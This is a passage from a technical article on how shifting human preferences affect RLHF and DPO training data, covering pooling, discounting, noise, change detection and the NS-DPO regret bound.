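where p̄_k is the average true share over those k rounds. Bias is the error that old preferences introduce, and it remains however many labels each round has. Variance comes from having a limited number of labels, and it shrinks as more rounds go in. With 100 labels a round, the two examples come out as follows, in percentage points.

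| True preference for A | Rounds used | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for four rounds, then 30% | Newest | 0 | 4.6 |
| 80% for four rounds, then 30% | All five | 40 | 1.8 |
| 55% throughout | Newest | 0 | 5.0 |
| 55% throughout | All five | 0 | 2.2 |

Between these extremes, it is usually best to keep some of the old data. If the share moves steadily by Δ per round, the average over the last k rounds lags behind the present share by Δ(k − 1)/2. When the share is near 50% and each round has 100 labels, using the last three rounds gives the smallest error if the share moves 2 points a round, and using the last six does if it moves half a point. With 1,000 labels a round and a drift of 2 points, the best number is two, because older rounds add less when the newest round is large.

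Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the same trade-off for learning in general. If a model trains on the r most recent observations, its statistical error shrinks as √(ν/r) and its drift error grows as rΔ, where ν measures how flexible the family of models is and Δ is the most the data distribution can shift from one observation to the next. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), so a more flexible model needs to train on more observations.

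In practice nobody knows Δ in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm starts with the newest data and keeps doubling the amount it uses as long as the longer and shorter stretches give similar results. They prove that its error stays within a constant factor of the best available bound. But the algorithm targets the distribution that the newest data came from, which includes any temporary disturbance in the newest round.

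### Errors that a whole round shares

The calculations so far assume that labels within a round err independently. Often they won't. If the developer rewords an instruction or the raters are tired, many labels move in the same direction at once. Suppose each round's share is off by a random amount with standard deviation s, on top of ordinary sampling error. Then, approximately,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p_t) \approx s^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

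Collecting more labels in a round reduces sampling error but not the disturbance shared by the whole round. If the true share preferring A is 55% and the disturbances have a standard deviation (s) of 5 points, the standard error is about 7 points with 100 labels and still about 5 with 10,000. Even with 10,000 labels, about 16% of rounds would show a majority for B if the disturbances are normally distributed. Five rounds of 100 labels have a standard error of about 3 points, lower than that of one round of 10,000, provided that the disturbances are independent between rounds.

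*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, and that a reward model would then fit an average over the raters' states of mind. If the conditions persist and push judgments in the same direction, collecting more labels under them will not remove the effect. If raters' judgments also shift together, each label adds less information than an independent one would. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. It notes that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from ranking chatbot answers.

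Some direct but small-scale evidence suggests that judgments shift by batch. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts over several batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. For two of the three, long runs became more common from the fifth batch onward, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the same batches. Fatigue would explain this pattern well.

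*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, provides a second example. One annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate showed no trend within either batch. The items came in random order, so a difference in content is a less likely cause. But on the hidden repeats, this annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none the other way, too few to confirm that their standard had changed.

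*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface as well as the raters' preferences. If a developer redesigns the rating screen between rounds, the labels can change even when preferences haven't. Because the redesign affects every label in the new round, adding raters gives a more precise estimate of how people answer on the new screen but may not show whether their preferences have changed.

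### Learning the round instead of the preference

The pooling formula describes a pair of answers that appears in every round, but most real prompts appear in only one. A large network can often use clues to a comparison's round, such as the topic or the style of the model that wrote the responses, to fit each round's judgments separately. It might give cautious answers high scores when they are written in the older chatbot's style and low scores when they are written in the newer one's. A future answer's score would then depend on which round it resembled, and the network would still have no way to represent that preferences had changed.

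In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide evidence that reward models pick up details of this kind. They trained a small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could measure how much better the models predicted it after training on it. In PRISM, where responses came from 21 chatbots, the chatbot's identity was the strongest predictor of memorisation.

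In the other dataset, the models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. These people wrote English as well as the others and discussed similar topics. But almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to bring in less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised something specific to this group. Because education and recruitment wave were so closely linked, the models could have memorised something about the raters' background or about how the second wave worked.

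Memorisation also occurs in commercial systems. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on one of its language models, describes reward models whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data twice. The team limited the first stage of training, on about 4 million examples, to a single pass. This should make the model memorise fewer individual labels, but it gives less protection against a quirk that thousands of labels share, because the network can learn that in one pass. Testing on held-out comparisons from the same round won't expose the quirk, since the test labels have it too.

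### A population that switched or one that was always divided

Suppose a developer inherits 1,000 undated labels for the painkiller pair, with 700 for A and 300 for B. The five-round history could have produced them, but so could several populations whose preferences never changed. Each person might pick A 70% of the time. Alternatively, 70% of people might always pick A while the rest always pick B, or 40% might always pick A while the rest have no preference and choose at random. The reward model learns the same gap of +0.85 in every case.

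Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous either-or choices reveal the average preference on a question but not how people differ around that average, unless everyone picks the same answer. If two populations have the same average, any test that uses such data to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, no matter how much data is collected.

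Part of their solution is to ask the same person twice. Let D_diff be the chance that two different raters disagree, and D_same the chance that one rater gives two different answers. Then

$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ is the variance between people's average answers, counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. With a 70:30 split, different raters disagree 42% of the time. If everyone shares the same 70% tendency, a rater also disagrees with herself 42% of the time and the gap is zero. If everyone's choice is fixed, she never does and the gap is 42 points. To find people with no preference, Saravanan and colleagues would let raters decline to choose. They checked these results only on synthetic data built to fit their model.

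Without dates, repeated answers from the same rater aren't enough to tell whether preferences changed over time or differ between people. Suppose each rater in the five-round history answers twice within a single round. Across the whole dataset, answers from different raters differ 42% of the time, and a rater's own two answers differ 34% of the time. A population that never changes gives the same two figures if four fifths of people pick A 80% of the time and the other fifth pick it 30% of the time. This happens because an average over dates has the same mathematical form as an average over people.

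The developer would want to respond differently in the two cases. If the population switched, most people now want the direct answer. If it was always divided, most still want the cautious one, and a system that adapts to each user might serve the minority better. The dates of the judgments would usually distinguish the two cases, because a divided population sampled the same way each time would give about 70% in every round. But a change in the pool of raters can produce the same drop, as described earlier. To rule that out, the developer needs answers from the same people before and after the drop.

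## Telling a lasting change from noise

A developer can separate a change in a rater's preference from her ordinary inconsistency by asking her the same question at least twice in each of two sessions. If her answers differ more between the sessions than within them, her preference has probably changed. Psychologists use this design to study choices between gambles. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, distinguish repeats within one session ("replications") from repeats in a later session ("repetitions") because people may learn something between sessions.

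### Disagreement within and between sessions

Suppose a rater picks A with probability p in the first session and q in the second, and sees the comparison twice in each. Two answers disagree when one is A and the other is B. This has probability 2p(1 − p) for the two answers in the first session and 2q(1 − q) for the two in the second. Write D_within for the average of these, and D_between for the chance that an answer from one session disagrees with an answer from the other. Then

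$$D_{\text{within}} = p(1-p) + q(1-q), \qquad D_{\text{between}} = p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = p^2 - 2pq + q^2 = (p-q)^2$$

Suppose a rater chooses option A over option B with probability p = 0.8 in the first session and q = 0.3 in the second. Answers from different sessions disagree 62% of the time. Answers from the same session disagree 32% of the time in the first and 42% in the second, an average of 37%. The difference between 62% and 37% is 0.25, the square of the 0.5 change from p to q. For a rater who chooses A 70% of the time in both sessions, both kinds of disagreement are 42% and the difference is zero.

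With two answers per session, the estimate is easy to compute by hand. A rater scores 1 if she chose one response both times in the first session and the other response both times in the second. She scores −½ if she chose each response once in each session, and 0 otherwise. The average score over many raters estimates the average of (p − q)². This average detects changes that cancel out in the overall share. If half the raters go from choosing A 80% of the time to 30%, and the other half go from 30% to 80%, the overall share for A stays at 55%, but the average score is still 0.25.

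Squaring makes small changes very hard to detect. If everyone moves from 55% to 45%, the expected score is only 0.01, and the developer would need more than 10,000 raters to detect the change reliably. The developer can detect a small shift in one direction with far fewer labels by using the overall share.

The kidney study in *Moral Change or Noise?* has the right design for separating change from noise because it showed six comparisons twice in every session. However, its measure of response stability mixes the two by pooling all of a person's answers to a scenario. With 400 people who each pick one patient 80% of the time, an estimate that separates change from noise would have a standard error of about 0.014 for one scenario and one pair of sessions, which is precise enough to detect changes of around 20 percentage points per person.

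In their "true and error" approach, Birnbaum and Wan make the stronger assumption that a person has a definite preference at any moment and departs from it only by mistake, such as by misreading the question or pressing the wrong button. If mistakes have probability e, disagreement within a session is 2e(1 − e). If a fraction f of people reverse their preference between sessions, disagreement between sessions is higher by f(1 − 2e)². Disagreement of 18% within sessions and 34% between them would mean that people make mistakes 10% of the time and that a quarter of them changed their minds. These estimates are easier to interpret than (p − q)², but the approach fits badly when a rater is torn between two replies.

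### Memory, moods and drift

The derivation assumes that, for a given p, the rater answers each repeat independently. This assumption can fail if she remembers her earlier answer. If the rater who stays at 70% recognises a repeat within a session half the time and copies her earlier answer, disagreement within sessions falls from 42% to 21%, while disagreement between sessions stays at 42%. The difference of 0.21 looks like a real move of about 46 points. Randomising the layout, as the kidney study did, and placing other questions between the repeats make her less likely to recognise them.

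A preference that changes during a session can be mistaken for noise. *Supplement to Birnbaum and Quan (2020)* reports simulations of people whose preferences could change between two replications. The true and error analysis still estimated fairly accurately how common each pattern of preferences was, but it overestimated the error rates. A rater who starts to dislike disclaimers halfway through a session would likewise look noisier than she is, and the estimated change between her sessions would be too small.

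Even a correct estimate of the change between two sessions does not show that the change will last, because the person may have been in a bad mood on the second day. More sessions help. If preferences drift gradually, answers from sessions further apart will disagree more, whereas moods that vary independently from day to day do not produce this pattern. Birnbaum and Wan report that people in earlier gambling experiments reversed their choices less between blocks of questions that were close together in time. This suggests that preferences persist and move gradually, at least for gambles.

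*Individual true and error model* (2020) notes that experiments that follow one person this way often need several sessions of an hour or more each. Developers also cannot easily choose consistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the differences in their measure of inconsistency.

### How many labels a developer needs

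To test for a shift in the overall share, a developer can compare two rounds directly. If the true share is p₁ in one round and p₂ in the other, the number of independent labels needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-b})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, 1 − b is the power (the chance of detecting a real shift), and each z is the matching point on the normal curve. With α at 5% and power at 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The last column of the table uses an α of 0.025%, for reasons explained below.

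| Share preferring A | Labels per round, testing one topic | Labels per topic per round, testing 200 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 40% | 40 | 100 |
| 55% to 45% | 390 | 1,000 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | 1,570 | 4,050 |

Halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. With only 100 labels per round, a developer would miss a shift from 55% to 45% about 70% of the time, so failing to detect a change is weak evidence that preferences stayed the same.

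The 390 labels also have to be independent. If each rater gives ten labels, and labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises to about 740. Asking the same people in both rounds can reduce the number needed, because stable differences between them cancel out. In the extreme case where a tenth of people switch from A to B and everyone else gives the same answer both times, about 80 people would be enough.

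Disturbances that affect a whole round are a bigger problem. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the previous section. If a developer collects 10,000 labels in each of two rounds and tests for a change while allowing only for sampling error, the result will be significant about 85% of the time even when there is no lasting change. The developer should measure how much the share usually moves across several past rounds and judge new shifts against that.

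### False alarms and waiting for evidence

A developer who tests 200 topics at the 5% level should expect about ten false alarms if nothing has changed. If preferences have changed on 20 of the topics and the test detects 80% of real changes, the developer should expect to flag 16 of those 20 correctly and about nine of the other 180 by mistake, so over a third of the flags will be wrong.

One solution is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but requires about two and a half times as many labels per topic. Another is to collect fresh labels on the flagged topics in the next round and keep only the topics that shift in the same direction again. In the example, about 13 real changes and fewer than one false alarm would remain. The second test also gives a better estimate of each shift's size, since topics flagged in a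 noisy test tend to look more changed than they are.

Change-point detection builds this patience into the method. A common version, the cumulative sum, updates a running total after every label:

$$S_n = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_n)}{P_{\text{old}}(y_n)}\right)$$

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the latest label, y_n, under the old preference and under the suspected new one. The total rises when labels fit the new preference better, and crossing a threshold raises an alarm, on which the developer acts. If the preference for A falls from 55% to 45%, the method amounts to adding one for every label that favours B and subtracting one for every label that favours A, without letting the total go below zero. With a threshold of 20, the alarm comes on average about 155 labels after the change, and false alarms occur about once in 2,800 labels. Raising the threshold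 to 35 increases the average delay to about 305 labels but reduces false alarms to about one in 61,000.

These figures assume that the developer already knows both shares and that the labels are independent. One disturbed round of 500 labels could push the total past either threshold. If disturbances of 5 points are normal, it is safer to update the total once per round and scale each step to that variation. A developer could then confirm a lasting shift of 10 points in about three rounds, with fewer than one false alarm per 100 rounds.

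### Finding the cause of a shift

Once the fifth-round drop from 70% to 40% in the painkiller case has persisted, the developer can look for its cause by holding one thing fixed at a time. A simple way to start is to keep some of the same raters in every round. Suppose a fifth of the new labels come from returning raters, who still pick the cautious answer 68% of the time, while newcomers pick it 33% of the time. The total is still 40%, but almost all of the drop comes from the change of raters. Returning raters are an imperfect control because they have had more practice, and those who disliked the task may have left.

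To isolate the effect of new guidelines, the developer can randomly split current raters into two groups and have both judge the old comparisons again, one group using the old guidelines and the other the new ones. If all the raters used the new guidelines, any difference from the first labels could reflect the guidelines, a change in taste since then, or both. In the invented results below, the original and current raters come from the same population.

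| Comparisons | Date of labels | Guidelines | Share preferring the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Then | Old | 70% |
| Old | Now | Old | 68% |
| Old | Now | New | 43% |
| New | Now | New | 40% |

Two points of the 30-point drop come from the passage of time, 25 from the new guidelines and three from the new prompts and responses. The split would depend on the order of the steps if, for example, the new guidelines mattered more for the new responses than for the old ones. Each group of raters also needs to train on only one set of guidelines, since raters who have learned the new rules may find it hard to forget them.

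Wording and layout need similar care. Yeh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the wording of instructions and the order of options sway people more on subjective topics. If the cautious answer appears on the left half the time, a habit of picking the left-hand answer will not favour it. Randomly giving raters one of two equivalent wordings shows how much the wording matters. When Ghafouri and colleagues made small wording changes in a supplementary survey, about 13% of people scored equivalent content inconsistently.

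The choices offered to raters also matter. Yeh and colleagues found pairs in which both replies were harmful or wrong, and raters without a "both are bad" option had to pick one arbitrarily. If a new policy produces more such pairs, they will move the overall share towards 50%, as raters without a preference do.

Asking raters the same question again will not reveal every misunderstanding. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply her own reading consistently. If a rater's reading of the word changes between rounds, her answers will look the same as if her preference had changed. To tell the two apart, the developer would have to interview raters or ask about each quality separately.

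### Why the person changed

Choices alone cannot show why a person's preferences changed. A rater who has checked the chatbot's medical advice and found it reliable could give the same labels in every session as one who has grown tired of reading warnings. With more repeats, researchers could measure the change more precisely but still could not tell the two raters apart.

*Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that developers need information about people's reasoning as well as their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions of that study also ranked the patients' features by importance and described how they had decided. Such accounts could help distinguish the two raters here, although people do not always know what influenced them. The developer could also run an experiment, showing a random half of raters evidence of the chatbot's accuracy to see whether their judgments change.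 If they did, that would show that the evidence can change judgments, but not that it caused the earlier change.

### Training that treats disagreement as error

Some training methods assume that a certain fraction of labels are mistakes and correct for them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability ε, below one half, of being the reverse of the rater's true preference. Write ℓ(y_w, y_l) for the ordinary DPO loss on a comparison as recorded and ℓ(y_l, y_w) for the loss with the two responses swapped. An older method, label smoothing, gives the swapped version a small positive weight. Robust DPO gives it a negative one:

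$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the robust loss equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose the true preference is for A and the label is flipped with probability ε. Averaging over correct and flipped labels cancels the terms for the swapped comparison and leaves the term for the true one with a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. Robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

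Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by reversing 40% of the labels at random, then training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. This test favours robust DPO because the artificial errors match its assumption exactly. The team also tested it on a public dataset of human judgments with unknown errors, using other AI models to judge the results. For Llama-2-7B, the larger of two models, robust DPO raised the win rate by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

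The same correction can make a model worse at following a change. Suppose a fraction m of the labels for one pair favour A. Label smoothing then leads the model to predict a preference of (1 − ε)m + ε(1 − m) for A, while robust DPO leads it to predict (m − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier five-round example, 70% of the pooled labels favour the cautious answer, but only 30% of current raters prefer it. If the developer assumes that 10% of labels are random flips, the predicted preference for the cautious answer is 66% with label smoothing and 75% with robust DPO.

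| Training method | Learned preference for the cautious answer | Distance from the current 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 70% | 40 points |
| Label smoothing | 66% | 36 points |
| Robust DPO | 75% | 45 points |

Label smoothing comes closer to what raters now want only because it pulls every prediction towards 50%. Robust DPO moves the prediction further away, and the policy can magnify the error. In the earlier calculation with β at 0.1, robust DPO would raise the odds of the cautious answer from about 4,800 to 1 to about 59,000 to 1. At an assumed flip rate of one in six, the correction gives exactly 80%, the share in the first four rounds, by removing the current raters' disagreement as if it were error.

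Choosing ε from the data does not solve this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory but tune it by cross-validation in practice, testing different values on data held back from training. If the held-back data come from all five rounds, they contain the same outdated majority. The developer would need to hold back recent labels to notice the change. A weak preference that never changes can cause a similar mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, but a 10% flip correction would raise that figure to 81%.

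Newer methods relax the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 10% more flipped labels can reduce a model's win rate by 30%. Its method estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is and how strongly the model favours one response. When the estimate is above one half, training can push the model towards the response that the rater rejected. This could help with outdated labels if the method identified the right ones, but it does not use the labels' dates. It also lets the model learn the main pattern in the data before estimating which labels are wrong. In the five-round example, that pattern is the old preference, so the method may well mark the newest labels as flipped.

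*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents methods that protect against a limited number of reversed labels, including ones an attacker has chosen to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. A real change of mind on one topic could look much the same, because it also reverses a small group of related labels. A developer using such a defence would need to check who gave the reversed labels, and when, before treating them as an attack.

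*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with changing standards by comparing only behaviour scored close together in time. A person watches an AI agent act and scores it continuously. The method takes a window of ten consecutive scored stretches of behaviour, about five seconds in all, and turns them into 45 pairwise comparisons. It treats two scores as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale. If the person becomes stricter over an hour, all the scores in a later window fall together and their order stays the same. This removes the effect of changes in strictness, but not of changes in what the person likes. If she prefers A to B in an early window and B to A in a later one, both comparisons enter the dataset with equal weight.

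## Giving recent feedback more weight

A developer who finds that a preference has changed can keep the old comparisons but count the recent ones more heavily. This starts from a model in which scores can depend on the date. The dynamic Bradley-Terry model adds the time t to the standard version:

$$P_t(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big)$$

In the five-round painkiller example, 80% of raters prefer the cautious Answer A in the first four rounds and 30% do in the fifth. The score difference can now be 1.39 in the early rounds and −0.85 in the fifth. But if scores could change arbitrarily between rounds, old labels would provide no information about current preferences, and the developer would be back to training on the newest round alone. So the methods below also assume that preferences are usually similar at nearby times.

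### Windows, restarts and discounts

Suppose the developer gives every label from round t a weight w_t. The same calculation that produced the pooled average now gives a weighted one:

$$\sigma(d^*) = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,n_t\,p_t}{\sum_t w_t\,n_t}$$

A sliding window gives the last k rounds a weight of 1 and all earlier rounds a weight of 0. Exponential discounting gives round t a weight of w_t = γ^(T−t), where T is the newest round and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5, labels from the previous round count half as much as labels from the newest round, and labels from the round before that count a quarter as much.

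Discounting also reduces the effective amount of data. For rounds of equal size, the weighted data are about as informative as (Σw_t)²/Σw_t² full rounds. The table applies this formula to the five-round example, with 100 labels in each round and standard errors in percentage points.

| Method | Learned share for A | Equivalent rounds of data | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 30% | 1.0 | 4.6 |
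| Discount factor 0.3 | 45% | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 54% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Window of two rounds | 55% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 68% | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| All five rounds | 70% | 5.0 | 1.8 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, the cautious answer still ranks slightly ahead. The ranking reverses only if γ is below about 0.41, and even at 0.3 the learned share preferring the cautious answer is 15 points higher than the share among current raters. With γ at 0.3 and β at 0.5, a policy that began at 50:50 would give the cautious answer 40% of the time, compared with 16% if the scores matched current raters' preferences.

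Discounting helps more as new rounds arrive. If the sixth round also comes out at 30%, a discount factor of 0.5 lowers the learned share to 42%, so the ranking reverses after one new round. It would take three such rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, and six with no discounting.

In the table, a discount factor γ of 0.5 gives less bias and a lower standard error than a window of two rounds. This advantage depends on the sudden change in the example. If the share instead moves steadily by Δ per round over a long history, discounting lags behind the current share by Δγ/(1 − γ) and uses the equivalent of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) rounds. A window of that many rounds has exactly the same lag, so neither method is better. With 100 labels a round and a share near 50%, the best discount factor is about 0.46 if the share moves 2 points a round and about 0.72 if it moves half a point.

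A third method, restarting, discards all old data at fixed intervals. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, describes the trade-off in choosing the interval. It must be short enough that the best policy changes little between restarts, but long enough that the system does not spend too much of its time relearning. Restarts are simple to add to an existing algorithm, but the result depends on when the last one happened. In the painkiller example, the learned share is 30% if the last restart came just before round five, 55% if it came a round earlier and 63% if it came two rounds earlier.

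All three methods make the system more sensitive to disturbances that affect a whole round. In the earlier example of a steady 55% preference for A, with disturbances of 5 points and very large rounds, the newest round alone wrongly shows a majority for B about 16% of the time. This falls to 9% with a discount factor of 0.3, 5% with 0.5 and 1% when all five rounds count equally. A later section covers evidence that pooling rounds can work well in practice.

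### Discounting inside DPO

Son and colleagues apply exponential discounting to DPO and call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). Because DPO expresses a response's score through the policy, the best policy changes when the scores do, and the developer wants the one for the present time T. The training labels come from times up to T − 1. Fitting the present policy to a label from an earlier time t_i treats that label as if someone had given it today. The mistake is likely to be larger for older labels, so NS-DPO reduces their weight:

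$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\log\sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = \beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})}{\rho_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})}$$

Here n is the number of comparisons and ρ_θ is again the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The newest labels have a weight of 1. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and as γ approaches 0 only the newest labels count. The developer needs the date of each label and one extra number, γ, but no separate model for each date.

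Differentiating the loss shows what each comparison contributes to training:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NS}} = -\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\sigma(-h_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}$$

As in ordinary DPO, each comparison pushes the policy towards the preferred response in proportion to σ(−h_i), the probability, under the policy's implied scores, that the rater would choose the other response. NS-DPO multiplies this push by the discount.

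An old label can therefore have more influence than a new one. With γ at 0.95, a label from 20 steps before the newest has a weight of 0.36. If the model gives the rater's choice a 10% probability, σ(−h_i) is 0.9 and the label contributes 0.32. A new label that the model already predicts with 90% probability contributes 0.10. Discounting limits the influence of old labels when they conflict with new ones, but the model still learns from both.

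The effect is less clear for prompts that appear only once. If a pair has a single label, its loss is lowest when the score difference is infinite, whatever positive weight the label has. A network flexible enough to fit each label separately could therefore learn an outdated preference as completely as a current one. In practice, developers stop training well before that point and the network generalises across similar prompts, so the weights do matter. How much they matter depends on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large parameters. Son and colleagues add such a penalty in their theoretical analysis, partly to prevent infinite scores.

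Using one discount factor for every topic can also weaken lessons that are still valid. Suppose raters judged responses to a rare kind of dangerous request 60 steps ago and the topic has not come up since. With γ at 0.95, each of those labels has about 4.6% of the weight of a new one. The preference may not have changed, but training now does less to teach it to the model. A developer could avoid this by discounting only on topics where there is evidence of change, but would then have to test each topic.

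### Learning error and tracking error

Discounting leaves two sources of error. For a single pair of answers, let o_i be 1 if label i favours A and 0 otherwise, and let w_i be its weight. The gap between the labels and the present preference p_T splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i w_i\,(o_i - p_T) = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,(o_i - p_{t_i})}_{\text{learning error}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,(p_{t_i} - p_T)}_{\text{tracking error}}$$

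Learning error comes from the randomness of individual labels, and tracking error comes from changes in people's preferences since they gave those labels. In the painkiller example with γ at 0.5, after dividing by the total weight, the tracking error is 24 points (54% minus 30%) and the learning error has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Collecting more labels in every round would reduce only the learning error.

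Son and colleagues extend this split to policies in which a response's score depends linearly on d features, with weights θ*_t that can change over time. They do not assume any particular pattern of change. Instead they limit its total amount with a variation budget, B_T:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert_2 \le B_T$$

Each term is the distance the true parameters move in one step. In the painkiller example there is one parameter, the score difference, and it moves from 1.39 to −0.85, which uses a budget of about 2.2. A gradual decline between the same two values would use the same amount. A preference that moved from the first value to the second and back would use twice as much.

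In the preprint of their paper, Son and colleagues derive a bound on the error in the estimated parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its main terms are

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{learning}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{B_T}{T(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}}_{\text{tracking}}$$

Reducing γ makes the tracking term smaller. The learning term seems not to depend on γ, but only because the bound measures error relative to the discounted data. Turning it into a bound on the policy's performance multiplies both terms by about √(T(1 − γ)), which grows as γ falls. This is the cost of using less data. To balance the two, Son and colleagues recommend

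$$\gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

The formula gives γ ≈ 0.39 and a learned share of 49% for the painkiller example, with five rounds of labels, a present time of T = 6 and β = 1. This result agrees with common sense partly by luck, because the formula is meant for long histories. The formula also requires the developer to know how far preferences can have moved before choosing how much weight to give the evidence of that change.

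### What the guarantee promises

Son and colleagues measure the final policy by its regret, which is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible policy's, judged by preferences at time T. With the recommended discount factor, their bound becomes

$$R_T = \tilde{O}\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big)$$

The symbol Õ means that constants and logarithms are left out. Standard methods for learning from a fixed dataset with unchanging preferences have bounds that shrink faster, as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes four times as much data at that rate and 16 times as much at NS-DPO's rate of n^(−1/4). Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, which assumes unchanging preferences and random label errors of known frequency, has the same rate as NS-DPO.

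The number of labels per time step has a fixed upper limit in this analysis, so n can grow only as the history gets longer. The result therefore does not imply that buying very many labels in one round would make the error vanish. The short formula applies only when there is enough drift for the discount to remove most of the weight from the oldest labels. When B_T is zero, for example, it would wrongly imply perfect learning from any amount of data.

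A more serious problem is that no method can achieve this rate for every change that the budget allows. Suppose preferences stay the same for T − 1 steps and then change by the full budget in the final step. Every training label comes from before the change, so the data contain no sign of it, however long the history. Yet with B_T fixed, the bound still shrinks towards zero as n grows. The mistake appears to come from a step in the preprint's proof that spreads the tracking error over all T steps, using an inequality that fails for changes near the end. The rate remains plausible if the drift is spread evenly over time or ended well before the present. But the bound gives no guarantee after a recent change, which is the case a developer is most likely to worry about.

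Even when the change is gradual, the developer must know the budget in advance to set the recommended discount factor, and nobody can observe the budget directly. The analysis also requires some labels at every time step, known limits on the size of the parameters and features, and a reference model whose responses vary enough to reveal each feature's effect.

The formula is also hard to apply to a language model because d, if it is the number of trainable parameters, can be in the millions. With a million parameters, 100 steps and a budget of 3, the recommended γ is about 0.9998, and the oldest label keeps 98% of its weight, which is almost the same as not discounting. Son and colleagues chose their discount factors differently in the language-model experiments.

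A developer could choose γ by training on rounds up to a given date with different values and keeping the value that best predicts the next round. This directly tests how well the model predicts later feedback, but it relies on the future resembling the past. In the painkiller example, the first four rounds agree, so a test on them would favour little or no discounting just before the preference changed. Mazzetto and Upfal's method, which compares longer and shorter stretches of recent data, doesn't need the rate of drift to be set in advance, but it also can't respond until some new labels have arrived.

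### Tests with simulated drift

The simplest experiment in the NS-DPO paper has 16 possible responses and eight features. The researchers generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true parameters stayed fixed for the first third of the steps, rotated gradually to a new setting in the middle third, and then stayed there. The test used 100 comparisons from step 101.

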